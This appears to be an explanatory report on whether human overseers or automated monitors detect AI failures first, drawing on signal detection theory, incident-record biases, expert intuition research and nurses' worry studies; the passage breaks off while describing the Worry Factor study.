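# Whether human overseers detect AI failures earlier than automated monitors

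## What it means to detect an AI failure first

An AI system fails when it does something its makers or users did not want. For example, a chatbot might give false medical advice, a diagnostic tool might miss a bleed in a brain scan, or an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) might delete the wrong files. Some failures do their damage at once, but many go on for hours or weeks, and the harm grows until somebody stops them. Organisations therefore have both people and software check how a system behaves and raise an alarm when something goes wrong, and either may detect a failure first.

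Whether human overseers or automated monitors usually detect AI failures first depends on the failure, the person and the software. It also depends on what counts as detection and how many false alarms each side is allowed. An operator who suspects trouble every morning will often be the first to suspect real trouble, but this doesn't show that the operator is good at detecting failures.

### Four moments in a failure

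Suppose a faulty update goes live at 9:00 and a shop's AI assistant starts to invent order numbers. A support worker finds the replies odd at 9:20 but is busy and doesn't write to the engineers until 9:50. A program that tracks error rates raises an alarm at 9:40. The engineers withdraw the update at 10:30. A claim about who was first can be based on when someone or something noticed the failure, when a report or alarm went out, or when someone acted.

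Lead time is the time of the monitor's alarm minus the time a person noticed the failure, so it is positive when the person was first. Here it is 9:40 minus 9:20, or 20 minutes. If we count from the worker's message at 9:50 instead of the worker's first doubt, lead time is minus 10 minutes and the monitor was first. Both figures are correct, but the first is based on when the worker suspected a problem and the second on when the organisation heard about it from the worker. In either case, customers received invented order numbers for 90 minutes.

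Software raises an alarm almost as soon as it detects a failure, and a log records the time. The support worker raised the alarm half an hour after noticing the failure, and the time of noticing is recorded only in the worker's memory. Official records don't help much. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's draft reporting form collects the dates on which an incident started, ended and was noticed, without formally defining any of them. The form also leaves open whether a month and year are enough, and even a full date couldn't show which of two detections came 20 minutes earlier.

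Lead time is the difference between when human overseers and automated monitors detect a failure, so analysts can compute it without knowing when the failure began. They still need the start time to interpret the result. A 20-minute lead matters a lot in a failure that lasts half an hour, but very little in one that has lasted for months. A suspicion raised before anything had gone wrong may be a coincidence.

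Often the person or the monitor never detects the failure. In a silent failure, every automated check keeps passing, so there is no alarm time from which to subtract the time the person noticed. The person's lead can then be given only as a lower bound, the time between noticing the failure and its end. (Statisticians call such a value censored.) When only the monitor catches the failure, the same bound applies with a minus sign. Leaving these cases out badly distorts the result. Suppose that out of 100 failures, people alone catch 30, monitors alone catch 40, both catch 10 and neither catches 20. An average lead time over the failures that both caught covers only 10 cases, probably the easiest ones, so the four counts should be reported with any average.

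Acting on a failure is a further step after detecting it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system needs adequate knowledge of the situation, the power to change it, self-control and the right intentions. Someone who correctly detects a failure first but lacks the power to intervene cannot prevent the harm.

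### Overseers and monitors

In this report, an overseer is anyone who watches an AI system's behaviour or output and can report or stop it, including console operators, output reviewers, expert testers and attentive users. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for people with an assigned role, and divides their work into layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer looks at many cases together and sees that the model's accuracy is drifting. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces rules and contracts. The layers are suited to detecting different failures. A radiologist may catch a single absurd report within seconds but miss a slow decline that is obvious in a month of pooled results.

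Ordinary users also have to count as human overseers. Sidhu and colleagues observe that providers may have no way to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, until the people affected complain.

An automated monitor is any software that checks a system and raises an alarm. The simplest is a fixed threshold, such as a limit on the share of failed requests. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI providers add filters and fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers that more thoroughly check what the fast ones flagged, and programs that review stored logs at intervals. Some monitors are themselves language models, which read an agent's transcript, the record of what it was told, wrote and did during a task. Each design has a built-in delay. If a program reviews logs only at night, a person who notices a failure at noon may be ten hours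 earlier only because the program had not yet run.

### Knowing more than one can tell

People who sense an AI failure early often cannot say which cues alerted them. Noticing a failure in this way is tacit perception. The standard formulation of this kind of knowledge is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009).

Polanyi's earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), gives the examples. People recognise a face at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others. A physician cannot learn to recognise a disease from a textbook's list of symptoms alone and must also see it in patients. Polanyi also cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of these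 syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones.

That last detail matters for anyone who collects accounts of early detection, because an overseer's unease can track something real even when the explanation given afterwards is mistaken. Unease is also hard to report, since "this looks off" doesn't identify a fault that an engineer could look up. But tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Polanyi notes that once experimenters had identified the particulars, people could readily observe them. Once someone has put a cue into words, a programmer can try to build it into a monitor. The psychology of expertise covers how experts pick up such cues, but judging whether to believe their unease requires knowing its error rates.

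### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and entered psychology in the 1950s, provides the tools for that question. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. Every case presents the observer with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Failures produce more evidence on average than normal cases do, but the two ranges overlap, so a normal case can look worse than a real failure. The observer sets a criterion, the amount of evidence needed to raise an alarm, and flags any case that exceeds it. A flagged failure is a hit, an unflagged failure is a miss, a flagged normal case is a false alarm, and an unflagged normal case is a correct rejection.

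Two numbers summarise the observer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from failures and the average from normal cases, in units of their common standard deviation. At zero the observer cannot tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer demands. Both follow from the hit rate H (the share of failures flagged) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of normal cases flagged):

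d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width.

The same arithmetic applies to a nurse, a threshold or a language model. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. They add that detecting unfairness takes an extra step, because someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count a hit.

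For example, a reviewer might read 10,000 agent runs, 10 of which are failures. A hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give the reviewer a d′ of about 2.2, which is a respectable score. The reviewer would flag 7 of the failures and miss the other three, but would also flag about 500 of the 9,990 normal runs. About one flag in 72 would be a real failure.

Reviewers can change this by requiring more or less evidence, even if their ability to tell failures from normal runs (d′) stays the same. The figures below hold d′ constant.

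| Reviewer's criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Real failures flagged (of 10) | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 20% | 91% | about 9 | about 2,007 | 1 in 221 |
| As in the example | 5% | 70% | 7 | about 507 | 1 in 72 |
| Strict | 0.5% | 34% | 3 or 4 | about 53 | 1 in 16 |

The problem arises mostly because failures are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs were failures, the reviewer in the example would flag 700 of them along with 450 normal runs, so most flags would be correct. A suspicion is much more likely to be correct in a system already known to fail often than in one that works 999 times out of 1,000.

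Whether one real failure in 72 flags is tolerable depends on the stakes. At a minute per flag, someone needs about eight and a half hours to find seven failures, which is worthwhile if each would have leaked patient records but not if each is a clumsy sentence. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of what people take in from things they fail to notice, explains in a primer that observers shift their criterion according to the consequences of hits and false alarms. A hit rate alone therefore cannot show who is the better detector, because a lax criterion can raise it.

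### Why being early is not enough

Signal detection theory in this simple form does not account for how long detection takes. Sequential change detection, a neighbouring branch of statistics, studies how to detect a change quickly. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field. A stream of measurements behaves normally until some unknown moment and differently afterwards, and the task is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change while keeping false alarms rare.

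In one example, the average of a noisy measurement shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, which is too small a change to see in a plot of the data. The CUSUM procedure adds up the evidence from successive observations and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would detect the change much sooner, but it also raises a false alarm at observation 112, well before the change. Scoring only the first alarm would credit the lower threshold with a lead of 448 observations, even though that alarm was false.

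When false alarms have to be very rare, the average delay of the best procedures approaches

delay ≈ |log α| / D

where α is the permitted rate of false alarms and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the data look after the change. In the example D is 0.005, so by this formula a limit on false alarms ten times as strict costs about 460 more observations of delay. If the shift were twice as large, D would be four times as large and the delay a quarter as long.

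A detector can flag a failure earlier by requiring less evidence, which causes more false alarms, or by having better evidence, in which the failure stands out more clearly. Only better evidence is an advantage worth having. A support worker who understands what an order number is for may have better evidence than a program that counts failed requests, but the program has better evidence than any person when the failure is a faint drift in a number it measures. A fair comparison of lead times holds the false-alarm rates of humans and monitors equal, or at least reports them. An overseer who flags every run at its first line is never late, but engineers would still have to open all 10,000 runs, as they would have without the flags.

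### Why the records mislead

Most evidence on who noticed first comes from incident records, which people kept for other purposes, and the omissions do not cancel out.

Incident records omit failures that nobody found. Counting those failures requires an independent search, and hospitals offer a rare example of one. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems contained harm events that its own earlier review had found. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were absent, and the inspectors could not tell for another 16%. A study of who noticed first that relied on those hospitals' own files would therefore have missed about half the cases.

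When an overseer stops an AI failure before it harms anyone, the detection may not be recorded or credited to them. The EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, define AI incidents mainly by harm that has occurred, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI.

People also report only part of what they notice. Staff did not consider 46% of the events missing from the hospitals' systems to be harm, and it was not standard practice to record another 18%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that even among recorded events, hospitals passed on only 5 of the 15 that federal or state rules required them to report.

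Chatbot users signal problems even less often. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations and found that in 79% of the AI's failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the original replies with those of three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority still drew no visible reaction. Some of these users were fooled and others presumably noticed but didn't react, and the conversation looks the same in both cases. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures were invisible in this sense among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among the highly fluent, who push back and refine their requests more. Complaints therefore come disproportionately from a skilled minority of users.

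Underreporting makes people seem to notice failures later and less often than they do. Unrecorded false alarms have the opposite effect, making people seem more accurate than they are. Few people write down hunches that led nowhere, while a monitor's false alarms stay in its log. A story about an engineer who "just knew" gives one hit but no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate the engineer's sensitivity (d′).

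The monitors in incident records were built for failures that somebody had already imagined. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that many monitors for these services were adapted from ones designed for other cloud software. There were about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with about 74 in other cloud services. When people detect a failure first in such a service, part of the reason may be that no monitor was checking for it. Engineers who learn of a new kind of failure from a user can quickly write a check for it, and the monitor may well detect the next occurrence first. Tests with planted failures can instead favor monitors. If the designers of the test and of the monitor had the same dangers in mind, the monitor will do better in the test than against a failure that neither of them foresaw.

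## How experts sense that something is wrong

People who have worked with a system for years can notice a failure before a monitor does because they know what normal looks like in more detail than anyone has written down. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for experiments in which intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who studies skilled people at work, expected to disagree about this ability, but their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), endorses Herbert Simon's account of it. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. On this account, a nurse who sees that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as anyone who sees that a friend looks tired.

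### From familiarity to suspicion

An expert's sense that something is wrong starts with exposure. By one estimate that Kahneman and Klein cite, chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn that many. Most skills take less exposure. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of examples or being able to state the difference.

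Experts learn what to expect from familiar patterns. Suppose the support worker in the earlier example has read several thousand replies from the shop's AI assistant. One morning a reply looks odd. The worker rereads it, compares it with older ones and finds that the order number has nine digits instead of the shop's usual eight. The reply looked odd because the worker had unconsciously compared it with earlier ones, but finding the reason took a deliberate search. Kahneman and Klein likewise distinguish recognition, which is automatic and almost effortless, from checking an intuition, which takes attention and which people sometimes don't bother to do. They note that some physicians are good at realising that a case fits no familiar category, and only then look for the true diagnosis.

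Klein's version of this account, the recognition-primed decision model, came out of interviews with firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) asked 26 firefighters, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents and examined 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. In over 80% of cases, the commander recognised the situation as typical of some kind and took the action that went with it. Commanders showed signs of comparing two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. The interviewers asked first about rules and deliberate comparisons, and tried other explanations only when the commanders described neither, so any bias in their questions was probably against this result.

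*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by ShadowBox Training, a firm that builds its courses on Klein's work, describes the model as two loops. In the first, the expert matches the situation to a familiar type and recalls the relevant cues, plausible goals, typical actions and what should happen next. If events don't fit those expectations, the expert reassesses and looks for more information. If they do fit, the expert moves to the second loop, imagines how the typical action would turn out, and then carries it out, adjusts it or tries the next one. An overseer who notices a failure is in the first loop, where events don't match expectations. The model also implies that an overseer who knows no relevant patterns can't notice a failure this way, because they have no expectations for events to violate. According to ShadowBox Training, most of the decisions that didn't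 fit the model came from a single incident lasting several days, in which the firefighters lacked experience and called in outside consultants.

Crandall, a colleague of Klein's, and Getchell-Reiter used similar interviews in a neonatal intensive care unit, where nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports a sample of 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses at first couldn't describe how they detected the infections. When the researchers took them through specific incidents, they identified a range of cues, some of which were new to nursing and medical publications. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers in a later study confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and turned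 the cues into a training programme for new staff.

The nurses' perception was tacit, but it could be made explicit. Like other accounts of correct hunches, though, the interviews give no false-alarm rate.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists often report that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) looks bad the moment it appears, before they have found anything specific. Researchers can test these impressions because they know which images came from women with cancer, so they can count the wrong impressions as well as the right ones.

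Evans, Haygood and colleagues' *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016) reports four experiments with 49 radiologists who specialised in breast imaging. Each image appeared for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate eye movements, before a blank mask replaced it. The radiologist then rated how likely the image was to be abnormal, from 0 to 100. In the experiments with whole breasts, the radiologist also clicked on the most likely location. The researchers used only subtle cancers.

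Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.14 when the screen showed both breasts of one woman and 1.16 when it showed a single breast. A score of zero would mean guessing. One of the researchers told WBUR (2016) that this came to about 75% correct and that nobody would ever want to do real screening in half a second.

The radiologists could barely locate the cancer. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormal region, compared with 18% expected by chance. When they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, d′ was still 0.59, and small patches of tissue with no lesion gave 0.33 to 0.40. The signal they detected was spread through the tissue, mostly in its fine texture. Removing the coarse structure from the images left d′ at 0.97, but removing the fine detail lowered it to 0.26. Differences between left and right breasts can't explain the single-breast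 results, and ratings of breast density barely correlated with ratings of abnormality. In earlier work by the same group, people without radiological training performed at chance.

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, asked whether the impression is there before the cancer is. They showed 200 single-breast images, again for half a second each, to 23 specialists, most of them radiologists. There were 40 images of each of five kinds:

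- breasts with visible cancer
- healthy breasts of women with cancer in the other breast
- images from two years before a diagnosis, in which signs of cancer were visible in hindsight
- images from two years before a diagnosis with no visible signs at all
- images of women who stayed free of cancer

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen image from a cancer patient gets a worse rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The median radiologist scored 0.81 for visible cancer and close to 0.65 both for the healthy opposite breast and for the early images with signs visible in hindsight. For the early images with no visible signs, the median was 0.555. Twenty of the 23 radiologists scored above 0.5 on these images, and the best scored 0.674. The group result held up when the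 researchers dropped the two images with the highest ratings.

This effect is real but tiny. An AUC of 0.555 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 women with clear mammograms will develop cancer in the next few years, and a radiologist flags about a tenth of the 10,000 on first impression. The radiologist would flag about 14 of the 100, compared with 10 by flagging at random. A flagged woman's risk would be 1.4% instead of 1%.

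Even for visible cancers, a glimpse is much worse than a proper look. At a d′ of 1.16, a radiologist who recalled 10% of women for further tests would catch about 45% of cancers. Ordinary screening in North America catches 70 to 80% at about the same recall rate, according to figures cited by Evans and colleagues, who call the glimpse "nowhere near definitive" by itself.

A follow-up study, *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms* (Evans, Culpan and Wolfe, 2019), tested images taken three years before the cancer became visible. American radiologists, British radiologists, and British radiographers who read mammograms without a medical degree each had a d′ of 0.21 or 0.22, so extensive medical knowledge apparently didn't help. When the researchers mixed these early images with visible cancers, as would happen in a clinic, a fresh group of 18 observers could not tell the early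 images from normal ones. The six who read the most mammograms could, with a d′ of 1, but the researchers picked out those six after seeing the data, and a d′ that high for images with no visible cancer needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In the 2019 study, the number of mammograms read in the past year accounted for about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity across 41 readers, while years of experience accounted for practically none. If that also holds for overseers of other systems, a veteran who now reads few cases may have less of this skill than a newcomer who reads thousands, a concern wherever software takes over the reading.

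More time doesn't seem to strengthen the impression. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) let radiologists look for as long as they liked and found that they did not consistently do better than after half a second. Software can detect the signal too. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, improved radiologists' performance on early images by filtering out the coarsest structure, and *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that measurable features of an image predict a radiologist's first impression of it. A programmer could therefore build a monitor that uses the same features, even though no radiologist can name them.

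### Formulas and broken legs

Simple statistical formulas can make more accurate forecasts than people with real perceptual skill. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at forecasting outcomes ranging from college success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also report a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

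Much of the formulas' advantage is consistency. In 1970 Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only information the clinician already used, but it always gave the same answer for the same case, while people who see a case twice often reach different conclusions.

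Meehl also described a formula that predicts a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they were too rare to matter in the data behind it. An overseer of an AI service can be in the same position. If a shop changed its refund policy an hour ago, an employee who was at the meeting about the change can tell that the AI assistant's answer is wrong, while a monitor that checks answers against yesterday's policy will approve it.

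Overseers can easily mistake an ordinary detail for a broken leg, however, and overruling a good formula too often adds errors. Suppose a monitor classifies 90 of 100 outputs correctly and an overseer overrules it on 20 of them. The overseer would have to catch all ten of the monitor's errors just to break even. An overseer who overrules it on only four outputs breaks even by being right about two. Facts like the refund policy are worth acting on because they are close to decisive and someone else can check them. A vague feeling that a case is special, which the clinicians in Meehl's studies presumably often had, is neither decisive nor something others can check.

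How far this evidence applies to AI failures is debatable. The studies tested predictions of outcomes defined in advance, such as job turnover or throat infections, for which there were many past cases. Kahneman and Klein list the requirements for building and using a formula, including the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A monitor for a familiar kind of failure can meet those requirements, and in that case Meehl's evidence weighs heavily against relying on human judgement. Nobody can build such a formula for a kind of failure that has never been seen before, so Meehl's comparison between formulas and human judgement does not apply to it.

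### When a hunch deserves trust

Experts can't tell whether an intuition is correct by how sure they feel. Kahneman and Klein point out that correct and mistaken intuitions feel alike, and that confidence depends more on whether the information is consistent than on its quality. They propose checking instead whether the environment is regular enough to be predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities.

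The first is whether the environment is regular, meaning that cues people could in principle identify have stable relationships with what happens next. A burning building very probably gives signs before it collapses, but there are no usable public signs of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on them. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where better players win more often but still lose many hands.

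The second condition is an adequate chance to learn those regularities through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Without it, experience can even make people's judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them, and the prompt feedback he got falsely confirmed his intuitions.

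Both conditions apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions. Auditors may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud, and they won't necessarily notice the difference.

Kahneman and Klein think formulas clearly beat people in two situations. One is when cues are very weak, because people miss them or use them inconsistently. The other is when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Human overseers therefore have their best chance between these extremes, where cues are strong enough to learn from experience but nobody has yet built them into a monitor.

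### Recognising text that an AI wrote

People have learned cues of this sort from language models and use them to tell whether a model wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. There were 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and for each of these the researchers had a model write a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and a similar length. They disguised the AI text in two of the batches, paraphrasing it in one and "humanising" it in the other by giving the model a list of telltale signs to avoid.

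Four of the nine readers didn't use language models for writing, or didn't use them at all. They read only the first batch, where they flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The other five often used language models for work such as editing and copywriting. They flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4.4. The difference in confidence was too small to be much help in choosing reviewers.

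The majority vote of the five heavy users was wrong on one of the 300 articles, an AI article that it labeled human. The best automated detector, a commercial product called Pangram, made five errors on its best setting, missing one AI article and flagging four human articles as AI. Each heavy user alone made more errors than Pangram, with individual totals ranging from 12 to 64.

The table gives hit rates, with false-alarm rates in brackets, for three of the five batches. OpenAI released the models GPT-4o and o1-pro in 2024.

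| Detector | GPT-4o | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five heavy users | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Heavy user 4 | 90% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Heavy user 3 | 87% (7%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| Pangram, best setting | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (10%) |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 100% (0%) | 77% (0%) | 47% (3%) |
| Binoculars (open source) | 100% (0%) | 73% (0%) | 7% (0%) |
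| GPT-4o with the experts' written cues | 100% (10%) | 87% (7%) | 3% (3%) |

The panel did so well partly because its members looked at different things. Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, which cited words such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 36%, including "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three items. Grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%) followed. The experts knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do, whereas the inexperienced readers assumed the opposite. One expert looked for quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. Another noticed the names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles contained an Emily or a Sarah.

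Russell and colleagues collected these cues in a guidebook and had language models use it to detect AI text. The best GPT-4o version, shown in the last row of the table, was useless against humanised text. The experts may have known more than they put into the guidebook, or the model may have applied it badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But Pangram's results show that software trained on examples can recognise AI text about as well as the panel.

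Nobody had trained the five experts for this task, and the researchers never told them which of their answers were wrong. Their skill probably came from feedback outside the experiment, where they knew whether a person or a model had written each text they read. For example, someone who edits a model's drafts every day knows that a model wrote them and that people wrote the newspaper.

The study had only five experts, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly. The models are also several generations old. The study is good evidence that some people can acquire this skill, but only weak evidence about how common it is or how well it works on text from current models.

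### Recognising that an AI is wrong

An overseer of an AI system usually knows that an AI wrote the output and needs to find out whether it is wrong. Russell and colleagues didn't study that. They left out factual accuracy because their experts hardly seemed to use it as a cue. A model writes in much the same style whether a claim is true or false, so a reader who can always spot AI text may still not know which sentence in it is mistaken. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are a better basis for judging what overseers can learn.

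AI systems stay regular only for a while, because developers replace their leading models every few months. OpenAI released o1 while Russell and colleagues were still running their experiments. Heavy user 3 caught 28 of 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 5 of 30 from o1-pro and none from humanised o1-pro. This person had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but the new model used them too. Heavy user 2, who relied on vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that contained Claude's. The other experts mostly adapted without trouble, so a new model doesn't make everything people have learned useless. But heavy users 2 and 3 had no way to know that their cues no longer worked. Automated detectors also performed worse after the change, as the table shows. Kahneman and Klein's warning that changing conditions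 can make a formula obsolete applies to monitors as much as to people.

A separate problem is that fluent text can hide errors. The nurses in the neonatal unit could perceive changes caused by illness, but when a language model invents a court case or a drug dose, the sentence can read as smoothly as a correct one, and a reader who doesn't know the subject has nothing to notice. If people's confidence depends on how coherent the information is, they will also be surer of a coherent wrong answer than of a clumsy right one. Overseers are likely to do better when a failure disturbs the form of the output, such as an order number with an extra digit, or when they know the subject well enough to have expectations about the content.

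Feedback is often missing too. A user who believes a false answer may never find out, and in the conversations Potts and Sudhof studied, users gave no overt sign of most failures. Reviewers' own decisions can also cut them off from feedback. A reviewer who blocks a suspicious output seldom learns whether it was harmless, and one who approves a bad output hears about it only if someone complains. A reviewer could therefore read a hundred thousand outputs over a few years and learn very little about which ones were wrong.

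Experts may still develop intuition about AI failures, but it will probably be reliable for only some kinds. A programmer whose coding agent breaks the build finds out within minutes and can learn the warning signs, but a defect that surfaces a year later comes too late to learn from. Someone who oversees a medical chatbot may quickly learn to recognise a reply that ignores the question but never a plausible wrong dose, because no one tells them what happened to the patient. Before trusting an overseer's unease, an organisation would want to know how often that person has found out whether they were right about that kind of failure, and whether this was with the model now in use.

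## Nurses' worry and hospital early warning scores

Nurses on hospital wards get much of the feedback that expert intuition needs, because they watch the same patients for hours and soon learn who got worse. Hospitals also use early warning scores as a formal alarm for those patients. Researchers have measured how well each predicts deterioration, and nurses' worry does very well. But none of the main studies has timed a nurse's worry against a score's alarm in the same patients, so it is unknown how often nurses worry before the alarm, or how much earlier.

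### How an early warning score works

A nurse takes a patient's vital signs every few hours, and each reading adds points according to how abnormal it is. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) uses blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. A heart rate between 111 and 129 beats per minute adds 2 points, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026). A total of 3 or 4 means intermediate risk and 5 or more means high risk, though hospitals can adjust these thresholds to balance missed cases against false alarms.

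*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) describes other designs that some hospitals use. Under Australia's Between the Flags system, a single reading outside its limits triggers a response. Queensland's system combines limits on individual readings with a total score. A total of 3 may prompt the nurse to repeat the measurements within an hour, and a total of 8 requires an emergency call. These calls usually go to a rapid response team, whose clinicians specialise in patients who are getting worse quickly.

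An early warning score can stay low while a patient deteriorates. If a patient's lungs are failing, for example, the nurse may keep turning up the oxygen supply to hold the blood oxygen reading at a normal level. The normal reading adds no points to the score, but the nurse knows how much more oxygen the patient now needs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) reports that nurses often add a comment to the oxygen reading to alert the doctor to this, and that the comment can get lost among the other entries in the record.

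### What makes nurses worry

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of nurses on general wards in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015). They found 37 signs that trigger worry and grouped them under ten headings. Seven headings cover things a nurse can readily name to a doctor: changes in breathing, circulation, temperature or mental state, agitation, pain, and a recovery that isn't going as expected. The other three cover patients who say they feel unwell, patients who look wrong to the nurse, and cases where the nurse knows something is wrong but can't say why. Nurses mentioned slightly paler skin, patients who pressed the call button more than usual, and a certain look in the eyes.

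In 11 of the 13 studies that explored nurses' own accounts, nurses described knowing something was wrong without being able to say why. This did not come up in any of the five studies that analysed calls to rapid response teams. Nurses may call only when they can name a reason, or the people who record the calls may write down only reasons that can be named. Either way, call records understate how often nurses rely on perceptions they can't explain.

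Many of the studies describe nurses who worried about changes in vital signs too small to add points to the score, such as a breathing rate slightly higher than the day before. A nurse who reacts to such a change may simply have a lower threshold for concern than the score. The nurse may also have better evidence, because the score uses the same limits for everyone, while the nurse compares the reading with what is normal for that patient.

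Byrne and colleagues, who analysed 22 articles, likewise treat knowing the patient as central to nurses' worry. They give the example of a usually boisterous patient who turns sombre. A nurse who met the patient an hour ago would have no reason to find that odd. Byrne and colleagues suggest that heavy use of agency staff could weaken this kind of detection.

Hospitals differ in whether a nurse's worry is enough to call the rapid response team. In some, a nurse can call on worry alone. In others, worry only adds to a score, so the vital signs must have changed too. In still others, worry doesn't count at all. Byrne and colleagues cite a review at one hospital in which worry rather than an objective trigger prompted nearly 25% of calls. They also cite a study in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were worried and knew that the patient met the criteria.

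### The Worry Factor study

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses record their worry before anyone knew the outcome, so the study also includes worries that were not followed by deterioration. Nurses in two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic, an American academic hospital, rated every patient on a scale called the Worry Factor at the start of each shift and again whenever their worry changed. A rating of 0 or 1 meant that the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and ratings from 2 to 4 meant increasing worry or certainty that the patient was.

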